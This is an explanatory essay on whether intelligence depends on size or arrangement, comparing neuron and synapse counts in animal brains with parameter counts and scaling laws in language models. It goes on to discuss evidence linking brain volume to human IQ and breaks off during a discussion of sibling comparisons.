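# Brain Size, Architecture and Parameter Count: What Limits Intelligence, and What Scaling Says About a Ceiling

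## What does it mean for a brain or a neural network to be big?

An animal with a bigger brain is not always more intelligent. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found that an African elephant's brain had about three times the mass of a human one but only about a third as many neurons in its cortex, and elephants are not more intelligent than people. By contrast, artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have become far more capable as their developers have made them larger. Ohmae and Ohmae (2026), in *Brain-AI convergence*, a review comparing the circuits of brains and AI systems, say the key factor in recent progress was the enlargement of fairly simple circuits, along with huge increases in training data.

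One response to the elephant's large brain is that intelligence depends on how a brain or network is connected, what units it is made of and how well those units communicate, rather than on its size. On this view, a poorly designed machine would reach a limit however large it grew. Whether the record of AI counts against this view depends on what "size" means, because size can be measured in several ways, and a brain or network that is large by one measure may be small by another.

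### Neurons, synapses and the human totals

A neuron is a nerve cell. Its branching input fibres, the dendrites, collect signals from other neurons. When enough signals arrive together, the cell sends a brief electrical pulse down a long output fibre, the axon. A synapse is a contact through which one neuron influences another. Synapses vary in strength. Experience changes their strength, and most neuroscientists think these changes are the main physical basis of learning.

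Perception, language and reasoning all depend heavily on the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Its grey matter contains the cell bodies, and the white matter below consists mostly of the long fibres that carry signals between regions. *Aging and the human neocortex* (Pakkenberg, Pelvig and colleagues, 2003) puts the total length of insulated fibre in a young adult's white matter at 150,000 to 180,000 kilometres. The cerebellum, a smaller structure at the back of the brain, is best known for helping to control movement, but it also holds most of the brain's neurons.

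The human brain is usually said to have about 86 billion neurons, some 16 billion of them in the cortex, and roughly 100 trillion synapses. All of these figures are less certain than their constant repetition suggests. The 86 billion comes from four male brains, which researchers reduced to a uniform suspension so that they could count labelled cell nuclei in small samples. The mean was 86.1 billion and the standard deviation 8.1 billion, from which Goriely, in *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval for the population mean of 86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1/√4, or about 73 to 99 billion. A second group used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and obtained an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. Roberto Lent, who led that group, defended the 86 billion figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025), stressing how hard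 post-mortem work on human brains is, but he also advised caution in using such estimates. Goriely's statistical argument is stronger, since four brains are too few to fix an average to two digits. An error of 15 or 20 per cent matters little when comparing species, which often differ several-fold, but it would matter a good deal when comparing one person with another.

The cortical figure has a similar spread. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons, and in each study some people had at least twice as many as others. Scientific American's *The brain, solved* (2026) gives "some 100 trillion" synapses for the whole brain, but estimates from microscope samples of the neocortex alone, which makes up most of the human cortex, are higher. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex*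 (2001) reports an average of 164 trillion in five young men, and Pakkenberg and colleagues estimated about 150 trillion. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* records about 20 billion neocortical neurons with some 7,000 connections each, which gives roughly 140 trillion. The figure of 100 trillion is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it is more likely too low than too high.

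### Parameters, tokens and transformers

The artificial neuron is based on a simplified model of the biological one. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed treating each neuron as a logic device that either turns on or stays off, and argued that a network of such devices could perform simple calculations (Quanta Magazine, *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, 2025). A unit in a modern network is nearly as simple, since it only multiplies each input by a number, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. These multipliers and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. A layer is a set of units that work in parallel and pass their outputs to the next layer.

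A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training consists of showing the model enormous amounts of text and, after each batch, shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. The model's loss is its average prediction error:

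loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

If the model always gave the right token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69. At a probability of one tenth, the loss would be 2.30. Lower is better, and the loss would reach zero only if the model always gave the right token a probability of one.

Nearly all large language models are transformers or close relatives of them. A transformer first turns each token into a long list of numbers. Every layer then performs two operations on these lists. The first, attention, computes for each position in the text how relevant each earlier token is, and mixes in information from the relevant ones. For example, in "the elephant moved the log because it was strong", the list for "it" can take in information from "elephant". The second operation passes each list separately through a small network of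 ordinary units. After many such layers, the model converts the last list into probabilities for the next token. Because the layers share one design, a developer can widen them or add more of them without inventing anything new. Researchers can therefore study the effect of size in transformers while holding the design more or less constant, which they can't do with natural brains.

Some newer models, called mixture-of-experts models, have two sizes. The total number of parameters limits what the model can store, while the number active per token largely determines how much computing each token takes. These models replace the small network in a layer with many parallel ones, the "experts", and add a router that picks a few of them for each token. If a layer has 64 experts and the router picks 4, the model uses one sixteenth of that layer's expert parameters on that token and may use a different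 sixteenth on the next. Ohmae and Ohmae, who give DeepSeek's models as an example, compare the router to the prefrontal cortex, which they describe as a hub that switches between specialised regions, but they grant that the evidence for the likeness is still limited.

### Five quantities

Much of the disagreement about size comes from treating different quantities as interchangeable. There are five to distinguish, including arrangement, which is not a measure of size.

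| Quantity | In a brain | In an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Cubic centimetres of tissue, or grams | No real counterpart |
| Neuron count | Neurons in the whole brain, or in the cortex alone | Number of units |
| Connection count | Synapses | Parameters, total or active |
| Arrangement | Which neurons connect, by how short a route, and what each one computes | Architecture, such as the transformer |
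| Experience | What the animal or person has perceived and done | Tokens of training data |

A larger brain, or a larger part of one, does not necessarily contain more neurons. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) reports that the human cortex makes up 82 per cent of the brain's mass but contains 19 per cent of its neurons, and concludes that brain size can no longer serve as a proxy for the number of neurons across different orders of mammals. Among the five women's brains that Goriely re-examined, the second lightest had the most neurons and the second heaviest had the fewest, though five brains are too few to establish a trend.

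The number of connections is also not proportional to the number of neurons. The complete map of a fruit fly's brain contains 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections, or about 360 connections per neuron, compared with about 7,000 per neuron in the human cortex. Comparing the two by neuron count alone would therefore understate the gap in connections by a factor of about twenty. In artificial networks, the number of connections grows faster than the number of units as layers widen. A layer of 1,000 units that takes input from 1,000 others has a million weights, and doubling the size of both layers quadruples that number.

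A popular argument for the importance of size combines evidence about cortical neuron count, brain volume and connection count, which are different quantities. *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes that intelligence depends heavily on the number of neurons. It cites evidence that species with more cortical neurons seem cleverer, that people with bigger brains have higher IQs on average, and that AIs with "more neurons", which it treats as loosely the same as more parameters, do better on tests. The essay notes that, as far as its author knows, nobody has checked whether people with higher IQs have more neurons. In AI, the usual rough counterpart of a parameter is a synapse, so a rise in parameters is evidence about neurons only by analogy.

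Arguments about brains leave out experience more often than any other quantity. AI developers who enlarge a model usually also train it on more text, so some of the apparent benefit of size may come from the extra data. Ohmae and Ohmae cite an estimate that people need about one ten-thousandth as many words as a language model does.

### The claim in two parts

The view that size doesn't matter has several versions. In Scientific American's *Does Brain Size Matter?*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch concluded that neither brain size nor the absolute number of neurons sets people apart, and suggested that "perhaps our wiring has become more streamlined" or our synapses more sophisticated. Other researchers look to the cells. Nautilus' *We May Owe Our Intelligence to Our Unique Neurons* (2026) reports on work from the Hebrew University that treats a single human cortical neuron as a powerful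 computing device. In the preprint *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, human cortical neurons score well above rat ones on an index of how intricately a cell's output depends on its input. *Of mice and men* (2025), a computer reconstruction of mouse and human cortical circuits, traces the greater complexity of the human networks to the architecture of the dendrites, because the number and size of the neurons cannot account for it. Complexity in a cell or a circuit is not the same as intelligence in an animal, but these are serious proposals about what besides size could matter.

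Put exactly, the view makes two claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other:

(a) Volume is a poor measure of a brain's capacity.

(b) Arrangement matters more than the number of adjustable connections.

Claim (a) is about measurement. Large brains with modest abilities and small brains with impressive ones both support it. It could be true even if only the number of connections mattered, because volume might be a poor guide to that number. Claim (b) is much stronger. Testing it properly would mean varying the number of connections while holding their arrangement fixed, then doing the reverse, and comparing the gains. A comparison of elephants and people doesn't do this, because they differ in both at once, as well as in body, senses and way of life.

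Parameter count is itself a measure of size, so a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its parameters, data or training compute, bears directly on (b) and hardly at all on (a). If loss falls steadily as parameters increase within one architecture, then the number of connections matters, at least for that architecture and over that range, but nothing follows about volume. The cases of the elephant and the growing language model therefore conflict less than they first appear to, because the elephant's advantage is in volume and the model's is in connections. Some of the puzzle remains, since a large neuron can carry many synapses, and a brain with few neurons may therefore still have many connections.

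"Matters more" in (b) could also mean two things: that a feasible improvement in design would raise ability more than a feasible increase in size, or that design sets a limit that no increase in size can raise. Ohmae and Ohmae write that circuit structure critically determines the upper limit of what a circuit can compute. Later in the same review, they place intelligence "not in elegantly designed circuits but in large-scale attention circuits". The two statements are compatible if structure, which includes attention, sets the limit and scale determines how close a network comes to it.

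### How researchers measure intelligence

The meaning of "intelligence" varies as much as that of "size". *Brain Anatomical Network and Intelligence*, summarising a review by Roth and Dicke, notes that animal intelligence has no agreed definition or standard test. A common working definition is behavioural flexibility that produces novel solutions, in the wild or in the laboratory. Researchers typically give several species the same problem and compare how they do. But species are good at different things. Koch points out that honeybees can recognise faces and navigate complex mazes with fewer than a million neurons. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* criticises the habit of treating the "cognitive" parts of animal brains as general-purpose computers that vary mainly in overall capacity, and *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal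 Brains* denies that large-brained primates are uniformly "more intelligent" than other mammals. If these critics are right, any single ranking of species depends partly on the tasks researchers chose.

Research on people has a much more reliable measure of intelligence, called g. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and g is the general factor that statisticians extract from these positive correlations. It is stable enough for researchers to measure the same people's IQ repeatedly, almost 70 years apart. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* relates g to white-matter connections in nearly 39,000 participants. But g measures differences among people. An IQ of 130 means that someone scored two standard deviations above the average of a human reference group. The scale has no natural zero, and it gives no meaning to saying that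 a person is ten times as intelligent as a crow.

Language models are measured by their loss, which is their error in predicting text, and by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, often scored by the percentage correct. Loss is precise and changes smoothly, but it depends on the text and on how the developer splits that text into tokens, and it measures reasoning only indirectly. Benchmarks are closer to what people care about, but they can't show how far a model's abilities go once it answers every question correctly.

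These scales can't be converted into one another. A correlation between brain volume and g describes differences among members of one species, whose brains share broadly the same plan. A scaling law describes how prediction error changes as engineers enlarge one design, often by factors of hundreds or thousands. Comparisons between species cover a similarly wide range of sizes, but the design changes along with the size. Size could therefore have a weak effect among people and a strong one among models, and its effect could level off on one scale without doing so on the others.

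## Are animals with bigger brains or more neurons more intelligent?

Mammalian brains range from less than 0.1 grams in the Etruscan shrew to more than 9 kilograms in the largest whales. If mass alone determined intelligence, the effect should be obvious across so wide a range, and within some groups it is. Herculano-Houzel cites a 2007 meta-analysis of non-human primates in which absolute brain mass predicted a species' cognitive abilities better than measures that corrected for body size.

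Brain size is a poor guide to intelligence across different groups of animals. Cows and horses have brains four or five times as heavy as a macaque's. The capybara, a giant South American rodent, has a 75-gram brain, while the far more inventive capuchin monkey has a 52-gram one. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024) reports that gorillas and oxen both have brains of about 500 grams. *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human relative about a metre tall, made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres, roughly the size of a great ape's.

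### Correcting for the body

Large animals have large brains, perhaps because they have more muscle to move and more skin to monitor. The simplest correction is to divide:

relative brain size = brain mass ÷ body mass

Ranked by brain mass as a share of body mass, people, at about 2 per cent, are far above minke whales, at about 0.04 per cent, but below shrews and small rodents, some of which reach 10 per cent. Small animals tend to rank higher because, across mammals, brain mass grows more slowly than body mass. If brain mass grows as the two-thirds power of body mass, an animal 1,000 times heavier has a brain only 100 times heavier, so its ratio is a tenth as large regardless of its abilities.

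The encephalization quotient, or EQ, removes this trend by comparing each brain with the brain one would expect in a body of that mass:

EQ = brain mass ÷ (c × body mass^a)

Researchers fit the constants c and a to a reference group of animals. Harry Jerison, who made the measure standard in 1973, used c = 0.12 and a = 2/3, with both masses in grams. With these values, a 65-kilogram person with a 1,330-gram brain has an expected brain mass of 194 grams and an EQ of about 6.9. Eugène Dubois, who in the 1890s found the fossils once known as Java Man, devised a forerunner of EQ and used it to place his find halfway between apes and people.

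The encephalization quotient (EQ) is popular because it ranks humans first by a wide margin. Mahon gives values of 6 to 7 for humans, 4 to 5 for some dolphins and 0.5 to 1 for rodents. The middle of the ranking is less convincing, because capuchins score between 2.4 and 4.8 and gorillas and chimpanzees between 1.5 and 3, although the apes do better on cognitive tests. African elephants have an EQ of 1.3, about the same as camels and squirrels.

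The EQ ranking also depends on the exponent, which ranges from about 0.55 to 0.8 in published studies. If one species has 100 times the body mass of another, moving from the lowest exponent to the highest cuts its relative EQ by a factor of 100^0.25, or about three, which is enough to reorder much of the list. The reference group matters as much. Humans have brains around seven times the mass expected from mammals in general, but only 10 per cent off the mass expected from the sample of monkeys and more distantly related primates that Herculano-Houzel and her collaborators assembled. Gorillas and orangutans are the outliers in that comparison, because their bodies are unusually large for primates with brains their size.

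A more basic objection is that EQ relies on the assumption that any brain tissue beyond what the body needs is available for thinking, yet the same EQ means much more of that tissue in a large brain than in a small one. If thinking depends on neurons, the natural next step is to count them.

### How researchers count neurons

Every count is an estimate from a sample. In stereology, the older of the two main approaches, the tissue stays intact. Researchers slice the brain, pick pieces by a systematic random rule and count the cells inside small three-dimensional boxes under a microscope. They then scale up:

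total neurons = (neurons counted ÷ volume searched) × volume of the cortex

The isotropic fractionator, which Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published in 2005, is the suspension method behind the figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain. A researcher grinds the tissue in detergent, which leaves only the cells' nuclei, and marks them all with a fluorescent dye. An antibody that binds to a protein found in the nuclei of neurons shows what share of them are neuronal:

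total neurons = nuclei per millilitre × millilitres of suspension × neuronal share

Stirring the suspension spreads the cells evenly, so any drop is representative, but it also destroys all information about where in the piece a cell lay. When researchers applied both the fractionator and stereology to the same tissue, including a chimpanzee's visual cortex, the results agreed. The two methods' totals for the human cortex differ somewhat more. The fractionator gave 16 billion neurons, while stereological work summarised in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) gave about 19 billion in women and 23 billion in men.

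### Why primates fit more neurons into a gram

Once Herculano-Houzel's group had counts for many species, they could ask how brain mass changes as a brain gains neurons. They call the answer a neuronal scaling rule, and it differs between orders of mammals:

rodents: brain mass ∝ (number of neurons)^1.55

primates: brain mass ∝ (number of neurons)^1.06

A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times heavier, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only 11 times heavier. In the cortex alone, mass scales with the number of neurons to the power of 1.74 in rodents and 1.08 in primates, so a cortex with ten times as many neurons is 55 times heavier in rodents and 12 times heavier in primates.

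The explanation is the size of the cells. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, compare brain tissue to a bowl of peaches, each with one stone. Counting the stones in a known volume gives the density of peaches, which falls as the peaches get bigger. The supporting cells, which are mostly glia, stay at nearly the same density in every mammal examined, so a fall in neuron density means that the average neuron, including all its fibres, has grown. In most mammals, species with more cortical neurons also have larger ones, but primate neurons stay close to the same size. The difference remains when the long fibres of the white matter are excluded. According to *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, grey matter volume grows as the 1.59 power of neuron number in rodents and the 0.92 power in primates.

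Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas compared 41 species and found that in every group except primates, neurons get larger by the same rule as the cortex gains more of them. They infer that the earliest mammals also followed this rule, and that some change in the primate lineage nearly stopped the increase in neuron size. The comparison identifies what changed and roughly when, but not the genetic cause.

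A hypothetical giant rodent shows how much the difference matters. By the rodent rule, a 1.5-kilogram brain, the size of a person's, would hold about 12 billion neurons. To reach 86 billion it would have to grow to

1.5 kg × (86 ÷ 12)^1.55 ≈ 32 kg

Herculano-Houzel's own figure, presumably from unrounded inputs, is 35 kilograms, nearly four times the mass of the largest known brain. The same rule yields about 44 kilograms for 100 billion neurons, the number textbooks used to give for people. These figures are illustrations more than predictions, since they come from extending the rule to a brain more than 400 times as heavy as a capybara's.

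Herculano-Houzel used the same counts to describe the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. Her primate rule predicts 93 billion neurons for a 1.5-kilogram brain, and the observed average was 86 billion. On this view, people owe their abilities to having the small neurons of a primate and the largest primate brain. *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* finds that the brain's energy use is also what one would expect of a primate.

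The rule fits the whole brain better than it fits the cortex, the part that matters most to the argument. It predicts 25 billion cortical neurons, while the fractionator count was 16 billion. Herculano-Houzel calls this "slightly below expectations", but it is about a third below. The argument still holds, since 16 billion is far more than any other primate has, though "linearly scaled-up" describes the human cortex only loosely.

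### Elephants, bears and birds

Cortical neuron count, the number of neurons in the cortex or its counterpart in birds, accounts for several differences in intelligence that brain mass does not. The capuchin has about 1.1 billion cortical neurons, while the capybara has a larger brain but only about 0.3 billion. Owl monkeys have four times as many cortical neurons as agoutis, rodents with brains of similar size.

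The elephant was a more demanding test because nobody knew its neuron count beforehand. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted the neurons in the brain of one adult male African elephant. It had 257 billion, three times the human total, but 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum. The cortex had more than twice the mass of a human one but only 5.6 billion neurons, fewer than a human cortex has. Neuron count therefore correctly ranks humans above elephants only if we look at the cortex alone.

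That proviso deserves some suspicion. The same group had previously proposed that the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together was the best guide to cognitive ability, and by that measure elephants should be far more intelligent than people. They now suggest that the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons process signals from the trunk or from very low-pitched calls. This is plausible, since the elephant has about 45 cerebellar neurons for each cortical one, while most mammals have about four. But the group devised this explanation after seeing the result, and narrowed their hypothesis to the region where the neuron counts supported it.

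Science News Explores' *Dog wins tally of nerve cells* reports 623 million cortical neurons in a golden retriever and only about 250 million in a brown bear. A cat has about as many as the bear, in a cortex a tenth of the size. If the number of cortical neurons sets an animal's abilities, a bear should be no more capable than a cat and much less capable than a retriever, but nobody has properly tested these predictions.

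Birds offer a more independent check, because their brains evolved separately from those of mammals for some 300 million years and have no six-layered cortex. Crows and their relatives behave in sophisticated ways with brains of 6 to 15 grams. In 2014 this looked like evidence against both neuron count and brain mass as measures of intelligence. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen et al., 2014) cited unpublished data suggesting that birds have far fewer neurons than mammals, and concluded that neuron number does not track ability across classes of animals.

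Two years later Seweryn Olkowicz, Pavel Němec and colleagues published fractionator counts for 28 bird species, which largely removed the objection. Parrots and songbirds (which include crows) pack neurons even more tightly than primates do. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and has some 1.2 billion neurons in the pallium, the counterpart of the cortex, about as many as a capuchin has in its cortex. A blue-and-yellow macaw has about 1.9 billion, slightly more than a rhesus monkey. In 2022 Daniel Sol and colleagues compared estimated neuron numbers in 111 bird species with records of innovation, such as wild birds eating new foods or finding food in new ways, and found that species with more pallial neurons innovated more. Such studies have to correct for observation effort, because field records favour birds that people often watch, but they measure what animals do rather than relying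 on a general impression of cleverness.

The fractionator counts put these animals on a common footing:

| Animal | Brain mass (g) | Cortical or pallial neurons (billions) | Of these, per gram of brain (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,508 | 16.3 | 11 |
| African elephant | 4,619 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Baboon | 152 | 2.9 | 19 |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 1.7 | 18 |
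| Raven | 14 | 1.2 | 86 |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 | 1.1 | 21 |
| Capybara | 75 | 0.3 | 4 |

A raven's pallium and a capuchin monkey's cortex are laid out quite differently, yet both support flexible problem-solving with similar numbers of neurons. This is some evidence that neuron count matters in more than one kind of brain layout, although nobody has shown that ravens and capuchins are equally intelligent.

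An elephant's cortex has a third as many neurons as a person's but may have more connections. Mahon describes a comparison of 25 primate species in which synapse density was roughly 256 million per cubic millimetre and varied less than twofold, while brain mass varied 500-fold. If density is constant, the number of synapses is proportional to the volume of grey matter. Larger primates therefore have more synapses per neuron, with about 4,850 in one region of the human cortex against 2,160 in a macaque's. If elephant grey matter is anywhere near as dense in synapses, the elephant's cortex has more of them than a person's. The elephant would then be a counterexample to the idea that more connections mean more intelligence, as it is for brain mass. Since synapses are usually compared to the parameters of an artificial network, this would weaken the case from animals for adding more parameters.

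### The pilot whale

The long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin of the North Atlantic, is the hardest species to reconcile with the idea that more neurons mean more intelligence. Mortensen and colleagues used stereology on the brains of ten whales from a hunt in the Faroe Islands and estimated an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, with individuals ranging from 29 to 46 billion. The average is almost twice the human figure by the same method, yet the species' encephalization quotient (EQ) is only 2.39. If the number of cortical neurons determined intelligence, pilot whales should be more intelligent than people. Mortensen and colleagues concluded that the number of neurons does not account for humans' superior intelligence.

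Defenders of neuron counting dispute the pilot whale's neuron count. Whales share ancestors with cattle, giraffes and other even-toed hoofed mammals. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* worked out the scaling rules for those hoofed mammals and predicted that whales would follow them. That would give a pilot whale only about 3 billion cortical neurons, less than a tenth of the stereological estimate.

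*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) reports the first fractionator count of neurons in a whale. The researchers cut the right half of one male's cerebral cortex into 148 blocks, processed each separately and doubled the result, which gave 3.2 billion cortical neurons. The rule for non-primate mammals predicts 3.4 billion for a cortex of that mass. An earlier stereological study, from the Copenhagen laboratory that later counted neurons in the pilot whales, had estimated 12.8 billion for the minke.

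The two methods agree on chimpanzees but differ fourfold on the minke whale, which Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute to sparse sampling in the earlier minke study. That study examined 12 or 13 sections out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. They estimate that its average counting box held less than one neuron. Neuron density in the minke's grey matter also varies almost fourfold from place to place, so a few tiny samples could give a misleading count.

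Sparse sampling is a weak explanation for the gap, because counting few cells at random sites makes an estimate noisy but doesn't bias it upwards. Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 neurons per pilot whale and put their sampling error at about 8 per cent, and none of the ten animals had an estimate close to 3 billion. An error large enough to explain the gap would have to come from another source, such as non-random sampling.

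The two methods may also disagree about the minke's glia, by a factor of about two. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues argue that the methods agree on cells other than neurons, which would suggest that only the neuron count was wrong. They found 133 billion non-neuronal cells, and the earlier study found 98 billion glia. But their 133 billion includes the white matter, and they found only 47 billion in the grey matter. The Copenhagen group's pilot whale study counted cells only in the grey matter, and if the earlier minke study did the same, its 98 billion should be compared with the 47 billion.

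The low figure for the minke is still more credible, because it came from processing half the brain in full and matched a rule derived from other mammals. Whether it applies to the pilot whale is less certain. The count covers a single animal, and the minke is a baleen whale, whose lineage split from that of the toothed whales about 30 million years ago. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* (2019) compared ten cetacean species and found more densely packed cortical neurons in dolphins than in deep-diving toothed whales, so one whale can't safely represent them all. A fractionator count of a pilot whale would test this directly.

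### Number, packing and speed

Even a correct count might mislead if neurons differ in what they can do, as Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues acknowledge. Minke whales' cortical neurons have shorter dendrites than those of giraffes, whose brains are much smaller. The dendrites also have fewer branches and fewer spines, the small bumps that receive most incoming signals. Minke neurons also contain a heat-producing protein that appears in only about a third of cortical neurons in hoofed mammals. Paul Manger, a co-author of the study, has long argued that whales evolved large brains partly to keep neurons warm in cold water. If he is right, some of a whale's brain mass, and some of the energy its neurons use, go toward producing heat.

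Dicke and Roth (2015) review mammals and find large inconsistencies in the relation between intelligence and brain size, whether absolute or relative. The best predictor combines the number of cortical neurons, how densely they are packed, the distance between them and how fast their axons conduct signals, which together determine how much information a cortex can process. Having many neurons helps little if signals take too long to travel between distant ones, a problem that gets worse in larger brains.

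Packing density and the distance between neurons are not independent, because the average spacing between neighbours shrinks in proportion to the cube root of density. The human cortex has about 21,450 neurons per milligram of grey matter, 5.9 times the elephant's 3,660 or so, which means neighbouring neurons lie about 1.8 times as far apart in the elephant. The full difference in distance is greater, because signals between distant regions also have to cross a larger brain.

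On this account, even 37 billion neurons would not automatically make a pilot whale more intelligent than a person. Because the proposal combines several factors, it is usefully flexible but also harder to refute. A good fit to a handful of well-studied mammals is therefore weaker evidence for it than it would be for a single measure fixed in advance.

The disagreement with Herculano-Houzel is partly about neuron counts. In 2005 Roth and Dicke estimated about 11 billion cortical neurons for the African elephant and 11.5 billion for people, by multiplying the volume of the cortex by densities from a few areas. Totals that close could hardly explain the difference in ability, so something like processing speed had to explain it. The fractionator counts, 5.6 billion for the elephant and 16.3 billion for people, leave much less for speed to explain. The two views nearly agree about primates.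 *Evolution of the brain and intelligence in primates* (2012) concludes that differences in intelligence correlate best with the number of cortical neurons and synapses, together with processing speed. It also describes language as an "intelligence amplifier", which would make the gap between people and apes wider than neuron counts alone could predict.

Herculano-Houzel also allows a role for the brain's arrangement, specifically the relative sizes of cortical areas and the white matter behind the forehead, in combination with the number of neurons. She suggests that ability might rise exponentially with the number of neurons because neurons work in combination, but no measurements support this. People have roughly three times as many brain neurons as gorillas, and by her estimate gorillas have three times as many as baboons, but there is no scale for comparing the two differences in ability.

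### Can species be ranked on one scale?

Biologists have measured brains far more carefully than animal intelligence. Herculano-Houzel writes that the greater flexibility of monkeys over hoofed mammals is "anecdotally evident to any observer". That may be true, but such an impression is weak evidence for deciding which anatomical measure fits intelligence best. Because human observers are primates, they notice the abilities of hands and faces more readily than those of hooves or flippers.

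Shared ancestry adds a statistical problem. Primates have dense cortices, but they also have grasping hands, sharp forward-facing vision and, in many species, complicated social lives. If fifteen primate species outperform ten rodent species, that does not amount to 150 independent comparisons, because much of the difference could come from a few changes in one ancestral population. Herculano-Houzel deliberately leaves ancestry out of her analysis of how brain mass relates to neuron number. That is reasonable for predicting how many neurons a brain contains, but it would not be enough to show that neurons cause intelligence. Crows and parrots are the most helpful evidence on this question because they are so distantly related to primates.

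Some critics reject any single ranking of species by intelligence. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* finds even the notion of greater "complexity" problematic. Mortensen and colleagues see limited value in correlating neuron number with cognitive performance across orders or classes. These objections are strong against ranking species from shrew to human, but weaker against a narrower claim, such as that birds with more pallial neurons innovate more often, because that claim is about a specific behaviour and needs no general scale.

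Researchers know more about the anatomy of whales' brains than about how intelligently whales behave. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues place the minke between monkeys and great apes based on its neuron count alone, with no test of its behaviour. They object that popular claims of near-human intelligence in whales lack solid behavioural support, but their own ranking lacks it too. Captive bottlenose dolphins have learned to use symbols, interpret images and judge which of two quantities is smaller. Manger disputes how much this shows, since dolphins have not reached the last stage of understanding that a hidden object continues to exist. The pilot whale's cognitive abilities are unknown. It hunts squid by echolocation at depths of up to about 600 metres, and nobody has devised a way to give it the problems that a monkey or a crow can solve in a laboratory.

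## Do people with larger or better-connected brains score higher on intelligence tests?

Unlike whales and crows, people can all take the same tests, and their brains share one general plan. Comparing people therefore separates the effects of brain size from those of brain arrangement better than comparing species does. People's brains also differ in their wiring, but scanners can now measure some of these differences, so researchers can test whether size or wiring better predicts test scores.

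People with larger brains tend to score somewhat higher. In 1991, the first study to relate brain volume to IQ in healthy men using magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) found a correlation of 0.51, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, but it included only 20 men. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, pooled 454 correlations from 194 samples totalling more than 26,000 people. They included only studies that measured the whole brain in living people and gave a psychometric intelligence test. The average correlation in healthy samples was 0.24 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.27), and it did not differ between children and adults or between men and women.

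Earlier meta-analyses put the correlation at 0.33, 0.24 and 0.31, differing mainly because they used different studies and statistical corrections. To find out how much such choices matter, Pietschnig and colleagues repeated the calculation in up to 432 defensible ways, varying the participants' age and health, the quality of the tests and the method of averaging. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three-quarters of them were 0.26 or less. Some of the older figures were probably too high, since strong results seem to have been published more readily than weak ones and the reported correlations have shrunk over the years. Poor tests lower the correlation, because noise in the scores hides part of any real relationship. Studies using the best measures of g averaged 0.31, compared with 0.19 for those whose measures were only good.

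A single large study avoids the problem of mixing different tests and scanners. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used data from a British health study that scanned everyone on the same type of machine and gave them up to four short tests of reasoning, speed and mental flexibility. In 18,426 people with a scan and at least one test score, the correlation between brain volume and g was 0.276. An earlier analysis of the same project used only one of the tests and found a correlation of 0.18. The participants were aged 44 to 81 and all had white European ancestry, so the 0.276 figure may not hold exactly for other people, but it is close to the pooled estimate.

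Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences in IQ that brain volume accounts for statistically:

0.24² ≈ 0.06, or 6 per cent

IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so if one person's brain is one standard deviation larger than another's, the expected difference in their IQs is

0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points

In the UK Biobank, one standard deviation of brain volume was about 111 cubic centimetres, nearly a tenth of the average. Brain volume is a weak guide to any one person's IQ. If both follow a bell curve, the larger-brained of two random people has the higher IQ about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Among people with identical brain volumes, IQ would still have a standard deviation of 14.6 points.

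### Does a larger brain make a person more intelligent?

Brain size and test scores could be correlated even if brain size had no effect on intelligence. Wealthier parents, for example, might give their children better nutrition, which helps the brain grow, and better schooling, which raises test scores. Siblings share parents and usually a home, so comparing them removes most such differences. If the sibling with the larger brain tends to score higher, differences between families can't fully explain the correlation.

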